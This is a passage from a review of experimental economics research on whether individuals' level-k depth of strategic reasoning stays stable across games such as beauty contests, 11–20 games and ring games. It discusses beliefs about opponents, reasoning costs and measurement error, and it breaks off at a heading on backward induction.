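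Low ability doesn't explain the switching either. After the games, students took a 15-question version of Raven's matrices. Students who scored higher used level 1 more often and level 0 less, but scores did not significantly predict whether they switched at all. The estimated chance of switching was 94 percent for someone with 9 correct answers and 87 percent for someone with 13.

Incentives explain part of the pattern. Students were more likely to use a higher level when it would earn them more than the level below. But incentives only changed how often they used each level, and the model still predicted a mixture of levels in every game.

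Students might also have changed their beliefs about how deeply others reason. Cooper and colleagues reply that people have little reason to change them between games that differ only in whether an amount is 20 or 80. The argument is sensible but not decisive, because the experiment did not measure those beliefs. A student could reasonably expect a rival with 80 at stake to reason more carefully than one with 20.

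In the online appendix, Cooper and colleagues tried other assumptions about random errors, added players at levels 3 and 4, and allowed for the possibility that some people learned or tired during the experiment. The estimated share of people who switch ranged from 81 to 96 percent across these versions. About 11 percent of students may have moved up a level through practice, and there was no sign of fatigue.

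### Why a person might switch levels

Cooper and colleagues also offer a reason for switching, based on ambiguity aversion, a dislike of uncertainty about which odds apply. In their model, a person believes that the rival is at either level 0 or level 1. Level 1 is the right choice against the first kind of rival and level 2 against the second. The person chooses how often to play each level so as to maximise

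τ₀ × (average payoff against level 0)^η + τ₁ × (average payoff against level 1)^η

Here τ₀ and τ₁ are the probabilities of the two kinds of rival, and η is a number between 0 and 1. Each payoff is the amount the person earns above the worst possible outcome. Because η is less than 1, each additional gain against the same kind of rival is worth less than the one before, so the person would rather do moderately well against both kinds than very well against one and badly against the other.

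Suppose the right level earns 10 and the wrong one 0, the rival has a 60 percent chance of being at level 1, and η is 0.5. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would always play level 2. The person in the model plays level 2 about 69 percent of the time and level 1 otherwise. An observer would see an unstable level, even though the person's beliefs and ability had not changed.

This shows that switching can be a deliberate hedge, but not that the students were hedging. The model fits their choices slightly worse than one in which people switch at fixed rates.

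### Several heuristics instead of one level

Georganas and colleagues conclude more broadly that people have several heuristics, or simple methods for reaching a decision, one of which is counting steps of best response. They think the form of a game triggers one heuristic or another without people noticing. They compare this to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's idea of a "toolbox" of rules that people apply in different situations.

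The undercutting games seem well suited to the step-counting method. Students see the payoffs in a table, and the winning number is usually one below the opponent's, which draws attention to what the opponent will do. In the guessing games, players have to multiply numbers within unequal limits, and many may use a rule other than counting steps. Someone who counts steps only in the undercutting games would have a meaningful level only there, so comparing their results in the two kinds of game would tell us little about their ability.

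A 2012 draft by Georganas and colleagues has some direct evidence for this. They changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that one option was best whatever the partner did. People who work out best responses should have switched to it, but very few chose it, and overall play hardly changed. Most of these players were probably not calculating best responses.

The 2014 version cites a study by Shapiro and others that also supports this view. Players in a modified beauty contest earned money both for being close to a fraction of the average and for guessing an unknown quantity. The level-k model fitted their choices well when the first goal paid more, but poorly when the second did. The same people might well look like level-k players in one version but not in the other.

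Georganas and colleagues mention contrary evidence from De Sousa and others, who found that people who played non-strategically across ten beauty contests were more likely to do so in the 11–20 game as well. Whether someone reasons about others at all may therefore carry over between games, even if the number of steps does not.

The main problem with the multiple-heuristics view is that it explains the results after the fact. Georganas and colleagues did not identify the rule people used in the guessing games. They suggest that payoff tables encourage people to count steps, but every game in the Valencia experiment had a payoff table, and most students still changed level.

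The view also explains only some of the switching that Cooper and colleagues found. If the form of a game triggers a heuristic, people should change methods between the price game and the traveler's dilemma but keep the same method within each class of games. This fits the 46 percent of students who drew a new level for each class, but not the 43 percent who drew a new one for every game, since the four games in a class have the same form. Cooper and colleagues treat depth of reasoning as a choice with a random element, like many other choices.

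Despite this switching, the level-k model predicted the group's behaviour well. A version in which everyone has a fixed level, using only data from the other four classes, predicted an average price of 131.3 in the price game when both players' percentages were 20. The actual average was 131.0. When both percentages were 80, it predicted 163.0 and the actual average was 164.1.

### Instructions and comprehension tests

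Defenders of a stable level can reply that many people in these experiments had not learned how to play. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's participants read 19 screens of instructions and took a comprehension test that required them to calculate their own and their partner's best guesses in several examples. The Ohio students read five printed pages with two worked examples of payoffs and took no test. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* argues that such tests are essential because people outside the laboratory usually understand how their payoffs depend on what they do.

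The two groups did play differently. In the Ohio experiment, 14.2 percent of guesses exactly matched the prediction of level 1, 2 or 3 or of equilibrium, compared with 0.7 percent expected from random guessing. Georganas and colleagues give conflicting figures for Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data, 48.9 percent in the main text and 19.5 percent in the appendix.

Neither figure seems right. The first equals 43 out of 88, the share of people who matched one type in at least seven of the sixteen games, so it probably isn't a share of guesses. The second is too low, since those 43 people's exact matches alone make up about 30 percent of all guesses. The appendix's count may omit matches with predictions that aren't whole numbers. It includes no exact level-3 guesses in Ohio, where no level-3 prediction was a whole number. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's participants very probably made more exact guesses,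 but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Their levels were also more stable. When Georganas and colleagues applied their own method to the earlier data, people had the same level in two games 41.9 percent of the time, compared with 32.3 percent expected by chance. The ratio of swapped to unswapped ranks was 0.55, between 0.29 for the undercutting games and 0.89 for the Ohio guessing games. Estimating each level from eight games instead of one brought the ratio close to 0.29 at best. Using more games per estimate did not help in the Ohio data.

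Georganas and colleagues think the instructions or the test caused the difference, but nobody varied these while keeping everything else the same. Costa-Gomes and Crawford also recruited students on quantitative courses in San Diego and York, and used sixteen games instead of six. Georganas and colleagues say no student reported being confused about the payoffs, but this is weak evidence because a student can understand how a payoff is calculated without knowing how to find the best response.

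The Valencia students did have to pass a test, but they only had to show that they could read two players' payoffs from a table. They didn't have to find the best response to a rival's choice, so the test was much easier than Costa-Gomes and Crawford's.

Even if the longer preparation did make people more consistent, it may have done so either by removing confusion that had hidden their usual depth of reasoning or by teaching them to calculate best responses, a method some of them would not otherwise have used. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that randomly assigned people to short or long instructions and then gave everyone a different kind of game with no further training.

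## The case for a stable capacity hidden by beliefs about other players

In the Ohio and Valencia experiments, people had to guess how their opponents would think. If Anne expects a careless opponent in one game and a careful one in the next, she may play at different levels even though her ability to reason has not changed. A person could therefore have a stable capacity but play at varying levels below it, depending on what they expect of others and how much is at stake.

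### Reasoning as a cost

Alaoui and Penta's *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016) formalizes this idea. Each further step of reasoning takes mental effort and has a value that depends on what the player could gain from it. A player takes another step only while its value outweighs the effort. *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (Agranov, Potamites and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar model by the economist Syngjoo Choi, in which people cannot act smarter than they are but can decide that more thought isn't worth the effort.

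Suppose that Anne and Bob have these costs.

| Step | Cost to Anne | Cost to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1 | $2 |
| Second | $2 | $4 |
| Third | $5 | $8 |
| Fourth | $9 | $14 |

If each step is worth $3, Anne takes two steps and Bob takes one. If higher stakes make each step worth $6, Anne takes three and Bob takes two. Both reason more deeply when more is at stake, but Anne stays ahead. Each person's list of costs is stable, and that list and the stakes together determine how many steps they take.

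Beliefs then limit how much of this reasoning appears in a player's choice. A player's expressed level is either the number of steps they have worked out or one more than the number they expect the opponent to take, whichever is smaller. With $6 at stake, Anne plays at level 1 if she expects an opponent who doesn't reason at all, while Bob plays at level 2 if he expects an opponent who takes one step. Their ranks have swapped, although Anne still reasons more deeply than Bob.

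Cooper and colleagues found that students used higher levels more often when doing so earned them more, and the model can explain this. But it can also explain almost any pattern of levels, because an observer sees neither the effort reasoning takes nor players' beliefs about each other. To test the model, experimenters have to control at least one of these.

### Changing the opponent

Agranov and colleagues controlled beliefs by telling students who their opponents were. The 329 students, from New York University and the University of British Columbia, played the beauty contest with p = 2/3 in groups of eight. Some played against other students, some against seven economics graduate students who were trained in such games and had made their choices a few days earlier, and some against seven computers that picked numbers at random.

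The average guess was 35.1 against other students and 28.6 against the graduates. The share of guesses close to those implied by two or more steps of reasoning from 50 rose from 26 to 35 percent.

Playing against the random computers tests ability, because players don't have to predict anyone else's reasoning. The best guess against them is 31.8, or 33.3 for a player who ignores their own effect on the average. Only 49 percent of students guessed between 30 and 37. The rest failed to take even one step of reasoning correctly, and wrong beliefs about opponents could not be the reason.

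Another 54 students each made eight guesses, against groups ranging from seven computers choosing at random to seven graduates. As graduates replaced computers, 43 percent of the students lowered their guesses and never raised them. The average guess among this 43 percent fell from 34.3 to 16.2, which is from about level 1 to nearly level 3. A researcher who had seen only their guesses against the computers would have badly underestimated their capacity for strategic reasoning.

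The form may have encouraged this pattern, since it listed the eight groups in order on one page. Agranov and colleagues reply that many students did not respond to the order. The guesses of 44 percent moved up and down without any clear pattern, and their average stayed in the 40s whoever they faced. Beliefs about opponents can't easily explain this group's behaviour. If similar people made up a large part of the Ohio sample, their levels would have varied between games even if everyone's beliefs had stayed the same. Agranov and colleagues suggest this as a reason Georganas and colleagues found so little stability.

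### Ring games

In 2015, the economist Terri Kneeland introduced ring games, which measure depth of reasoning with fewer assumptions than the beauty contest does. Four players each choose a, b or c. Each player's payoff depends on their own choice and that of the next player in the ring, with player 1 following player 4.

*Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* (Jin, 2018) uses a pair of these games. In game 1, player 4 earns 20, 16 or 32 from b, depending on what player 1 does, compared with 8, 12 or 24 from a and 18, 14 or 20 from c, so b is always best. Against player 4's b, player 3 earns 20, 8 and 24 from a, b and c respectively, so player 3 chooses c. Against player 3's c, player 2's payoffs are 4, 10 and 16, so player 2 also chooses c. Against player 2's c, player 1's payoffs are 20, 32 and 6, so player 1 chooses b.

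Game 2 changes only the labels on player 4's options, so player 4's best choice becomes c. The other three payoff tables stay the same, but the best choice changes at every position.

| Position | Steps of reasoning needed | Best choice in game 1 | Best choice in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 4 | 1 | b | c |
| Player 3 | 2 | c | b |
| Player 2 | 3 | c | a |
| Player 1 | 4 | b | a |

Each person plays all four positions in both games. Someone playing as player 1 who never looks as far as player 4's payoffs sees no difference between the two games, so they have no reason to change their choice. A person who makes the right change has probably reasoned all the way to player 4's payoffs. Someone choosing at random would get both choices right at a given position only one time in nine.

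Economists call the result an order of rationality. A first-order rational player never chooses an option that is worse than another whatever the others do. A second-order rational player also assumes that the others avoid such options, and so on. Unlike the level-k model, this method does not have to specify what a level-0 player does. Below, "level" means the order of rationality that a person's choices show in these games.

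### Playing against rational computers

Earlier experiments had varied what people believed about their opponents. Alaoui and Penta, for example, told students that they were facing people who studied either humanities or mathematics and science. In *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, Chen, Fong and Lin (2024) instead tried to give everyone the same belief. They told participants that their opponents were computers programmed to earn as much as possible and to assume that every participant would try to do the same and knew the computers' goal.

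The experiment recruited 299 students at National Taiwan University, of whom 293 remained in the sample after computer crashes. They played two ring games in all four positions, followed by three guessing games. In the guessing games, two players each chose a whole number from 1 to 100 and earned more the closer they came to a fraction (2/3, 1/3 or 1/2) of the other's number. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose 1.

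Everyone also played all the games against choices that other students had made when facing the computers. These earlier players could not gain or lose from the new choices, so concern for fairness was no reason to play differently against them. Nobody received feedback until the end.

In the ring games, a person's level was the number of positions they got right in both games, counting back from player 4 and stopping at the first mistake. In the guessing games, it was based on how many rounds of ruling out bad options their guess would survive. When the fraction is 1/2, no number above 50 can be the best choice, so guesses from 26 to 50 counted as level 1, 14 to 25 as level 2, 8 to 13 as level 3, and 1 to 7 as level 4. A person's overall level was the lowest of their three results.

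The average levels in the table follow from the published counts.

| Measure | Against computers | Against earlier human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average level in ring games | 2.17 | 1.82 |
| Average level in guessing games | 1.99 | 1.62 |
| Students at level 4 in ring games | 25% | 15% |
| Students at level 4 in guessing games | 30% | 16% |
| Same level in both kinds of game | 38.2% | 41.3% |
| Same level expected by chance | 32.8% | 40.3% |
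| Pairs that swapped rank, divided by pairs that kept it | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Students tended to reach higher levels against the computers, as we would expect if doubts about other people normally hold some players back. In the ring games, 103 students had a higher level against the computers, 140 had the same level, and 50 had a lower one. In the guessing games, 43 had a lower level against the computers. Nobody should have done better against human choices if play against the computers showed each person's full capacity, so a single test against a computer measures capacity imperfectly.

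The evidence that people keep the same level is weak. Against the computers, the share who did so was 5.4 percentage points above chance, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058). Against human choices, it was one point above chance. The raw share was higher against human choices only because more students were at level 1 in both kinds of game, which makes matches by chance more likely.

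Of the 112 students who kept the same level in both kinds of game against the computers, 54 were at level 1 and 52 were at level 4. Only 5 of the 73 students at level 2 in the ring games were also at level 2 in the guessing games, and none of the 25 at level 3 stayed there, but 70 percent of those at level 4 stayed at level 4. The experiment therefore gives better evidence of a lasting difference between people who can and can't solve such games completely than of a personal number of reasoning steps. In a further analysis, the researchers predicted guesses better by sorting people into those who choose at random, those who only avoid clearly bad options, and those who play the equilibrium.

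Ranks were much more stable. Against the computers, the ratio of student pairs that swapped ranks to pairs that kept them was 0.30, and none of 10,000 simulations with random levels produced a ratio that low. Georganas and colleagues found a much higher ratio, 1.10, between two families of games.

Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of persistence in earlier studies to different beliefs about opponents. Their own results suggest that beliefs are only part of the explanation, because the ratio was already 0.37 against human choices. Most of the gap between Ohio and Taiwan therefore remains when people in both places face human choices. The games, instructions and methods of assigning levels also differed, and any of these could matter. Ring games do not guarantee stability either. In an experiment by Cerigioni and others, cited by Chen and colleagues, people's levels in ring games and beauty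 contests correlated at only 0.10.

The ratio also depended on the order of play. It was 0.53 against human choices among students who faced those first, and 0.32 against the computers among students who faced the computers first. This gives more support to the idea that beliefs disturb people's ranks. But when students faced human choices after the computers, the ratio was only 0.27, slightly lower than against the computers. Nothing in the second round fixed their beliefs about the human players, so something they had learned or practised against the computers may have carried over.

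### Limited by ability or by beliefs

If beliefs hide capacity, some people should be able to reason one step further but choose not to. Jin looked for such people among 184 Berkeley undergraduates by letting one player in the ring move last, after seeing the others' choices.

Suppose player 3 moves last. Player 2 no longer has to trust player 3 to predict player 4's choice, because player 3 can see it. But player 2 still has to reason through three steps: what player 4 will do, how player 3 will respond, and what to choose in return. If someone who normally stops at two steps now gets the answer right, their beliefs were limiting them. If they still fail, Jin classifies them as ability-bound.

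About 55 percent of choices at player 2's position were correct when everyone moved at once, compared with about 68 percent when player 3 moved last. Doubts about other players had therefore stopped some people from making the best choice. But 68 percent was still below the 78 or 79 percent at player 3's position in the original games. That position requires the same trust in others but only two steps of reasoning, so the third step itself was too hard for some people.

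Jin could sort 179 of the students. In the original games, 50 were at level 2 and 39 were at level 3.

| Level when all players move at once | Ability-bound | Belief-bound | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| Level 3 | 20 | 15 | 4 |

So 46 percent of these 89 students were ability-bound and 40 percent were belief-bound. At level 2, the belief-bound students also scored higher on the CRT than the ability-bound students, which suggests the distinction is real. The design can't separate the two groups at level 1 or level 4. It may also miss some ability-bound people, because seeing that one player moves last could make the reasoning easier to follow.

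A more direct way to remove doubts about an opponent is to have people play against themselves. *Essays on Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (Xu, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, did this with ring games on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Participants made choices against other workers and against themselves on the same page. When they played against themselves, no combination of choices paid more than the equilibrium.

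Seventy-six percent reasoned to the same depth against both opponents, which Xu takes to mean that their ability limited them. Only 10 percent reasoned more deeply against themselves. About 2 percent played the equilibrium.

The thesis gives ability a much larger role than Jin's experiment does, partly because the thesis doesn't look only at people at levels 2 and 3. But its figure of 76 percent may be too high. With both tasks on one page, a participant could save time by giving the same answers twice. Online workers may also have decided that the payment didn't justify much thought. In Alaoui and Penta's model, such a person stops at the same step against either opponent because further reasoning isn't worth the effort, even if they could go further for a larger reward.

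Other evidence supports real limits on reasoning, though. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner had each person choose both numbers in a two-player beauty contest and earn the sum of the two payoffs. Chen and colleagues report that 69 percent failed to choose zero for both, although they had no opponent's choice to predict.

People's beliefs about other players can also involve more than how many steps of reasoning those players will take. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland distinguish reasoning about what others will do from reasoning about them as rational players. Someone might expect an opponent to follow a habit or choose a favourite letter, and respond optimally to that. Jin reports that 47 percent of the people in their study reasoned further about others' behaviour than about others' rationality. A ring game would underestimate how deeply such people think.

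### What a computer opponent changes

Describing a rational computer to people may change how they think as well as what they believe about their opponent. Telling them that the computer expects them to maximise their earnings, and knows what they expect of it, comes close to explaining how to solve the game. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given some participants a hint and confused others. They propose a test in which people read about the computers and then play against humans. Without that test, we can't tell whether levels rose because of changed beliefs, the hint or both.

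Some of their own data do support an explanation based on beliefs. Many of the earlier human players had made mistakes, so the equilibrium choice was not always the most profitable against them. Twenty-five students seemed to be at level 2 or 3 in these ring games, but whenever they departed from the equilibrium, they made the choice that paid best on average. Eighteen of these 25 reached level 3 or 4 against the computers, compared with a third of the whole sample. They probably had a higher capacity than they showed and adjusted to weaker opponents, as the hidden-capacity view predicts, but these students made up only 9 percent of the sample.

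Results against rational computers also depend heavily on how the game is presented. In another experiment in Xu's thesis, 10 percent of 157 participants in Edinburgh solved the ring games completely, compared with 25 percent in Taiwan. In a similar experiment by Puente, where players moved in turn, 74 percent did. Xu suggests that the order of moves showed people where to begin, and that some simple rules of thumb also led to the right answer in Puente's payoff tables. Removing uncertainty about the opponent therefore does not give a measure of capacity that holds for all versions of a game. In Grehl and Tutić's experiment with the dirty-faces game, a logic puzzle, replacing human partners with rational computers made no difference.

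Capacity can also change quickly. Xu gave half of the Edinburgh participants a five-to-ten-minute tutorial on working back from the player with an obvious best choice. Afterwards, 45 percent of them learned to play the equilibrium in new ring games. The others read an equally long lesson on mixing colours and did not improve significantly on average. Many who had failed against the computers could do the calculations once they knew the method. Their earlier results measured what they could do without help, which may depend as much on experience with similar problems as on any lasting limit to their reasoning.

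## How much of the instability is measurement error

The low correlations between games described so far may mean that people have no stable personal level and reason to different depths in different games, or that they do have one and the games measure it badly.

### How error lowers a correlation

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people and not noise. Noise in either of two measures pulls the correlation between them towards zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

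observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

Suppose that people's depth of reasoning in two games has a true correlation of 0.6, and that each game measures it with a reliability of 0.4. The observed correlation will be 0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.24. A researcher who saw only this figure might conclude that depth barely carries over from one game to the other, when it actually carries over quite well. If either game had a reliability of zero, the observed correlation would be zero whatever the true one was. The reliability of the Ohio guessing games is close to zero.

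The formula assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated. If some people are tired or careless in both games, their shared errors can raise the observed correlation instead.

Small samples make the true correlation even harder to recover. With 72 people, an observed correlation of 0.24 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.45. Dividing by 0.4 to correct for unreliability widens the interval to 0.02 to more than 1, so the data would be consistent with almost no relationship or a perfect one. A study of this size would also have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant correlation.

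### One choice per game

A single choice can reflect a slip or a passing hunch. Averaging over several games cancels some of this noise. If one game has a reliability of r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over n equally reliable games as nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.4, the average has a reliability of 0.73 over four games and 0.91 over sixteen.

Chong and colleagues' matrix games suggest that r can be much lower than 0.4. The two eleven-game halves correlated at about 0.6, so if all the games were equally good measures, a single game had a reliability of only about 0.12. Two such games would correlate at about 0.12 even if nobody's underlying rank changed. Georganas and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they analyze single games. They call the level they give each student an assignment rule rather than a statistical estimate, because one choice provides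 no standard error.

A more direct check is to have people play the same game again. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016) did this with 144 students in Zurich in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*. Each student played three versions of the 11–20 game, or of a similar game with amounts from 1 to 10. They played each version three times, without feedback. Students made the same choice all three times in 26.9 percent of cases, and three different choices in 25.5 percent.

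A model in which everyone draws from the same noisy distribution of choices predicted 6.4 percent and 45.2 percent. The students were more consistent than the model predicted, which is evidence of real differences between people. But one choice often didn't reliably predict what the same person would do a few minutes later. Some of the switching may have come from changes in the procedure, since the researchers altered the payment rule after the first round and asked for predictions about other players before the third.

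### The wrong assumption about level 0

A researcher who infers a level from a choice has to assume what level-0 players do. If that assumption is wrong, the researcher can assign the wrong level even to a perfectly consistent person. The Zurich game that Goeree and colleagues call the Extreme version shows how large this error can be.

The ten amounts appear in a row of boxes, and a player earns the 20-point bonus by choosing the box immediately to the left of the other player's. In the ordinary game the amounts rise from left to right, so the box to the left always holds one point less. In the Extreme version the first nine amounts fall from 19 to 11, and 20 stays at the far right.

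| Amount in the box, left to right | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, if level-0 players choose 20 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A level-1 player who expects the other to take 20 should choose 11, which earns 31 points with the bonus. A level-2 player should choose 12, and so on up to a level-9 player, who should choose 19. Very few people reason nine steps ahead, yet 19 was a popular choice in Zurich.

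If level-0 players choose a box at random, each box has a one-in-ten chance of winning the bonus, except the one holding 20, which cannot win because no box lies to its right. Choosing 19 therefore earns 19 + 0.1 × 20 = 21 points on average, while 18 and 20 each earn 20. Since 19 is the best reply to random play, the same player choosing it would be classified as level 1 instead of level 9. The ordinary game does not have this problem at level 1.

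Wang and colleagues repeated the Extreme game at the University of Virginia, where 47 of the 72 students chose 19 or 20. From the students' written arguments, the researchers identified 31 as level 0. Only 12 of these 31 proposed 20, while 8 proposed 19 and the rest spread across the other boxes. Against these level-0 players, choosing 11 would earn an average of 11 + 20 × 12/31 = 18.7 points, less than the 20 points guaranteed by choosing 20. The best reply is again 19, and the best reply to 19 is 20, since no box lies to the left of 19. A choice of 20 could therefore come from a level-0 or a level-2 player.

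This reinterpretation is weakened by the fact that its new level-0 assumption fits the choices of unreflective players better than it fits what other players expected of them. A level-1 player responds to what they believe level-0 players do, and the 21 students who revealed their beliefs about level-0 players put an average of 70 percent of the weight on 20. Someone who held this average belief should still choose 11, which would earn them 25 points, over 19, which would earn them only about 21.

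Many students may not have been counting steps. Of the 47 who chose 19 or 20, 34 mentioned wanting a safe payoff. Goeree and colleagues attribute the choice of 19 to people knowing that others behave unpredictably. Choosing 19 gives up only one point compared with 20 and might win the bonus. When Goeree and colleagues asked students to predict how many of 23 other participants would choose each box, none of the 216 predictions in the 11–20 versions put everyone in the same box. *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times* makes the general point that one person can reach a choice by complex reasoning while another makes the same choice because it stands out, so the choice alone can't show how someone reached it.

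Levels are also hard to tell apart in the beauty contest because people start from different beliefs about how unreflective players guess. The beliefs that Wang and colleagues identified had a standard deviation of 21.3. If everyone with such a belief took exactly one step of reasoning, their guesses would have a standard deviation of about 14 (two-thirds of 21.3), while the standard guesses for levels 1 and 2 are only 11 apart.

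### Random choices that count as level 1

The statistical method for assigning levels can also add errors. Researchers usually assume that people make small mistakes more often than costly ones, then assign each person the level that makes their choices most likely. Georganas and colleagues point out that this method tends to assign level 1 when choices are random.

A level-1 player in a guessing game expects the partner to guess anywhere within a wide range, so the player's expected earnings fall only gradually as their guess moves away from the best one. The method therefore treats a wide range of guesses as plausible mistakes by a level-1 player. A level-2 player expects one particular guess, so expected earnings fall quickly with distance from the best reply, and the method treats only guesses near that reply as level 2. A random guess will usually fall outside that narrow range and be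 classified as level 1.

The Ohio results are roughly what we would expect if this happened often. Level 1 accounted for 49 percent of the levels in individual guessing games. A student at any level in one guessing game had a 40 to 53 percent chance of being at level 1 in another. A similar bias can favour the equilibrium type when its guess lies at the edge of the permitted range, because mistakes can then go in only one direction.

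These errors can make people look stable. Someone who guesses at random twice and is classified as level 1 both times appears to have kept their level. But the errors weaken any correlation, because they group people who are guessing with people who actually reason one step.

### Reading levels from messages

Researchers can look at a person's reasoning as one way to avoid inferring a level from a choice. Burchardi and Penczynski (2014), in *Out of your mind*, developed a method that gives people a financial reason to explain themselves. The experimenter pairs each participant with an anonymous teammate, and the two share their earnings equally. Before hearing from each other, both propose a decision and write a message to persuade the teammate to adopt it. After reading the messages, both submit a final decision, and the computer picks one of the two as the team's action. Participants can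 influence their teammate only through this proposal and message, which gives them a reason to argue clearly.

In Wang and colleagues' version, two research assistants read each message without seeing the proposed choice and recorded the lowest level consistent with it. They then saw the choice and recorded the highest level consistent with both. One pair rated the beauty contest messages and a different pair rated those from the 11–20 games, so one rater's habits could not create a correlation between the two sets of ratings.

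The researchers compared the first game of each kind, the beauty contest with p = 2/3 and the Extreme 11–20 game.

| Measure of depth | Correlation between the games | p-value | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed choice | −0.02 | 0.867 | 72 |
| Lowest level consistent with the message | 0.26 | 0.096 | about 43 |
| Highest level consistent with message and choice | 0.27 | 0.055 | about 50 |

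The messages suggest some stability that the choices don't show, but neither correlation is significant at the 5 percent level. Both correlations also include only the students whom the assistants could classify in both games, so part of the difference between choices and messages could come from which students were included. The sizes of these subsets are inferred from the p-values.

The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap considerably, running from about −0.25 to 0.21 for the choices and from about −0.05 to 0.52 for the lowest levels. If choices in each game had a reliability of 0.4, even the interval for choices would be compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5. The experiment is too small to show whether depth carries over from one game to another.

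Messages are also an imperfect measure. Of the 56 students with both a lowest and a highest level in the beauty contest, only 28 had the same level for both. People who write clearly may seem to reason more deeply in every game, which would produce a positive correlation even if their reasoning varied from game to game. Having to persuade a teammate may also make people think harder than they would alone. Fragiadakis, Knoepfle and Niederle raise this last concern in *Who is Strategic?* (2016) and note that Burchardi and Penczynski (2011) found no strong consistency between guessing games and hide-and-seek games.

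### Asking people to repeat their own guesses

Fragiadakis and colleagues devised a way to test whether people follow a rule even when the researchers don't know what the rule is. Stanford undergraduates played twenty two-person guessing games like those of Costa-Gomes and Crawford, without feedback, and then received a surprise second task. One group saw the same games again and earned more the closer they came to their own earlier guesses. Another group took the partner's role against a computer that repeated their earlier guesses, which they could not see. To do well, they had to reconstruct each guess and work out the best response to it. Each game reappeared after about 45 minutes on average.

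The researchers counted someone as successful if they were within half a point of the right number in at least eight of the twenty games. They used the same cut-off to decide who fitted a known type, such as level 1, level 2 or the equilibrium.

| Second task | Successful, among people who fitted a known type | Successful, among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat earlier guesses | 13 of 18 | 18 of 45 |
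| Best respond to earlier guesses | 21 of 26 | 10 of 50 |

In one control group, students could see the guess they had to respond to and gave the best response about 99 percent of the time, so arithmetic was not the obstacle in the main tasks. In a second, which tested memory, twenty students tried to repeat guesses they had made in reply to random numbers. They repeated an average of 3.9 out of 20 correctly, and nobody reached eight, so the students who succeeded in the main tasks must mostly have worked out their guesses again rather than remembered them.

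Only 30 percent of the students fit a known type. Most of these students could both repeat their own earlier guesses and respond to them, which suggests that they had thought about what a partner would do and were not just applying a formula.

The 18 people who could repeat their guesses without fitting a known type are a clear case of measurement error, because they followed rules that the level-k model didn't include. In 19 of the 20 games, one of them multiplied her target by the midpoint of her own limits, whereas a level-1 player would use the midpoint of her partner's limits. Any level assigned to her would have depended on the numbers in each game, so it could have changed between games even though her method stayed the same.

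The other 32 people, about half of the repetition group, could not reproduce eight of their guesses even for money. They seem to have had no fixed rule, so a better classification of their first guesses would probably not have revealed a hidden level. They weren't obviously moving between known levels either. Across the experiment, only 9 percent of students made more than three guesses that matched a known type other than their most frequent one. This differs from Cooper and colleagues' account, in which most people switch between recognisable levels, though their games were simpler and had fewer options.

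### Noise in people as well as in measures

The attenuation formula treats all variation between measurements as error, but some of it may be a real feature of how people make decisions. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) asked people several times, without giving feedback, what they expected an opponent to do in the same game. A large majority gave varying answers, and Friedman and Ward argue that neither learning nor measurement error can account for this. In their model, changing beliefs explained the data as well as random choice with fixed beliefs did.

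If a person's beliefs fluctuate in this way, their level really does change from moment to moment. They may still have a stable average, which enough games would reveal, but a forecast of their next choice will remain uncertain however good the measure is.

Several findings are hard to explain by any kind of measurement error. Random error weakens a positive correlation but makes it negative only by chance. In simulations by Georganas and colleagues, random levels had a 2.3 percent chance of producing as many rank reversals as they found between their two families of games. This is modest evidence against a strong stable trait. Random slips also don't easily explain why many Valencia students changed level only between classes of games, since slips would have disturbed their levels within a class too.

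The messages in Wang and colleagues' study are also evidence against a fixed level. The assistants identified 11 students as clearly level 0 in the beauty contest, 31 in the Extreme 11–20 game, and 13 in the ordinary 11–20 game, which everyone played two games after the Extreme version. These classifications don't depend on a researcher's guess about level-0 choices, although a student who wrote little could look less thoughtful than they were. Practice may explain part of the fall from 31 to 13, but the form of the game probably matters too.

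Measurement error could therefore be masking a moderate tendency for some people to reason more deeply than others across games, but much less likely a level that stays the same for each person in every game. Fragiadakis and colleagues suggest that the stable characteristic may be whether a person reasons strategically at all, since the level they reach can also change with their beliefs about others.

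### What a test-retest study would need

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure reliability directly instead of assuming a value for it. The same people would play several games from each of at least two families, then play equivalent versions later in the session and again some weeks afterwards. Low agreement within the session would indicate noise. If agreement was high within the session but low after several weeks, that would mean people have a consistent approach on the day but not a lasting trait.

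Participants should receive no feedback. They should face an opponent with a known rule, such as a computer program, so that their beliefs stay steady. Collecting messages in some of the games would show whether a person who changed level had started from a different assumption about unreflective players or taken a different number of steps of reasoning. Researchers could then use the reliability of each family of games to correct the correlation between families for attenuation.

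The sample would have to be larger than 72. A study needs about 134 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an observed correlation of 0.24, and about 350 to estimate that correlation to within 0.1 in either direction. Having each person play more games would reduce these numbers, because a more reliable measure makes the observed correlation larger. This would only work if people have a consistent level within each family of games.

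## Whether backward induction draws on the same ability

If some people are generally better at working through a chain of moves and replies, those who reason deeply in a beauty contest should also be good at backward induction in sequential games. Testing this requires a sequential game in which people play poorly almost only because they reason poorly.

### Why the centipede game is a poor test

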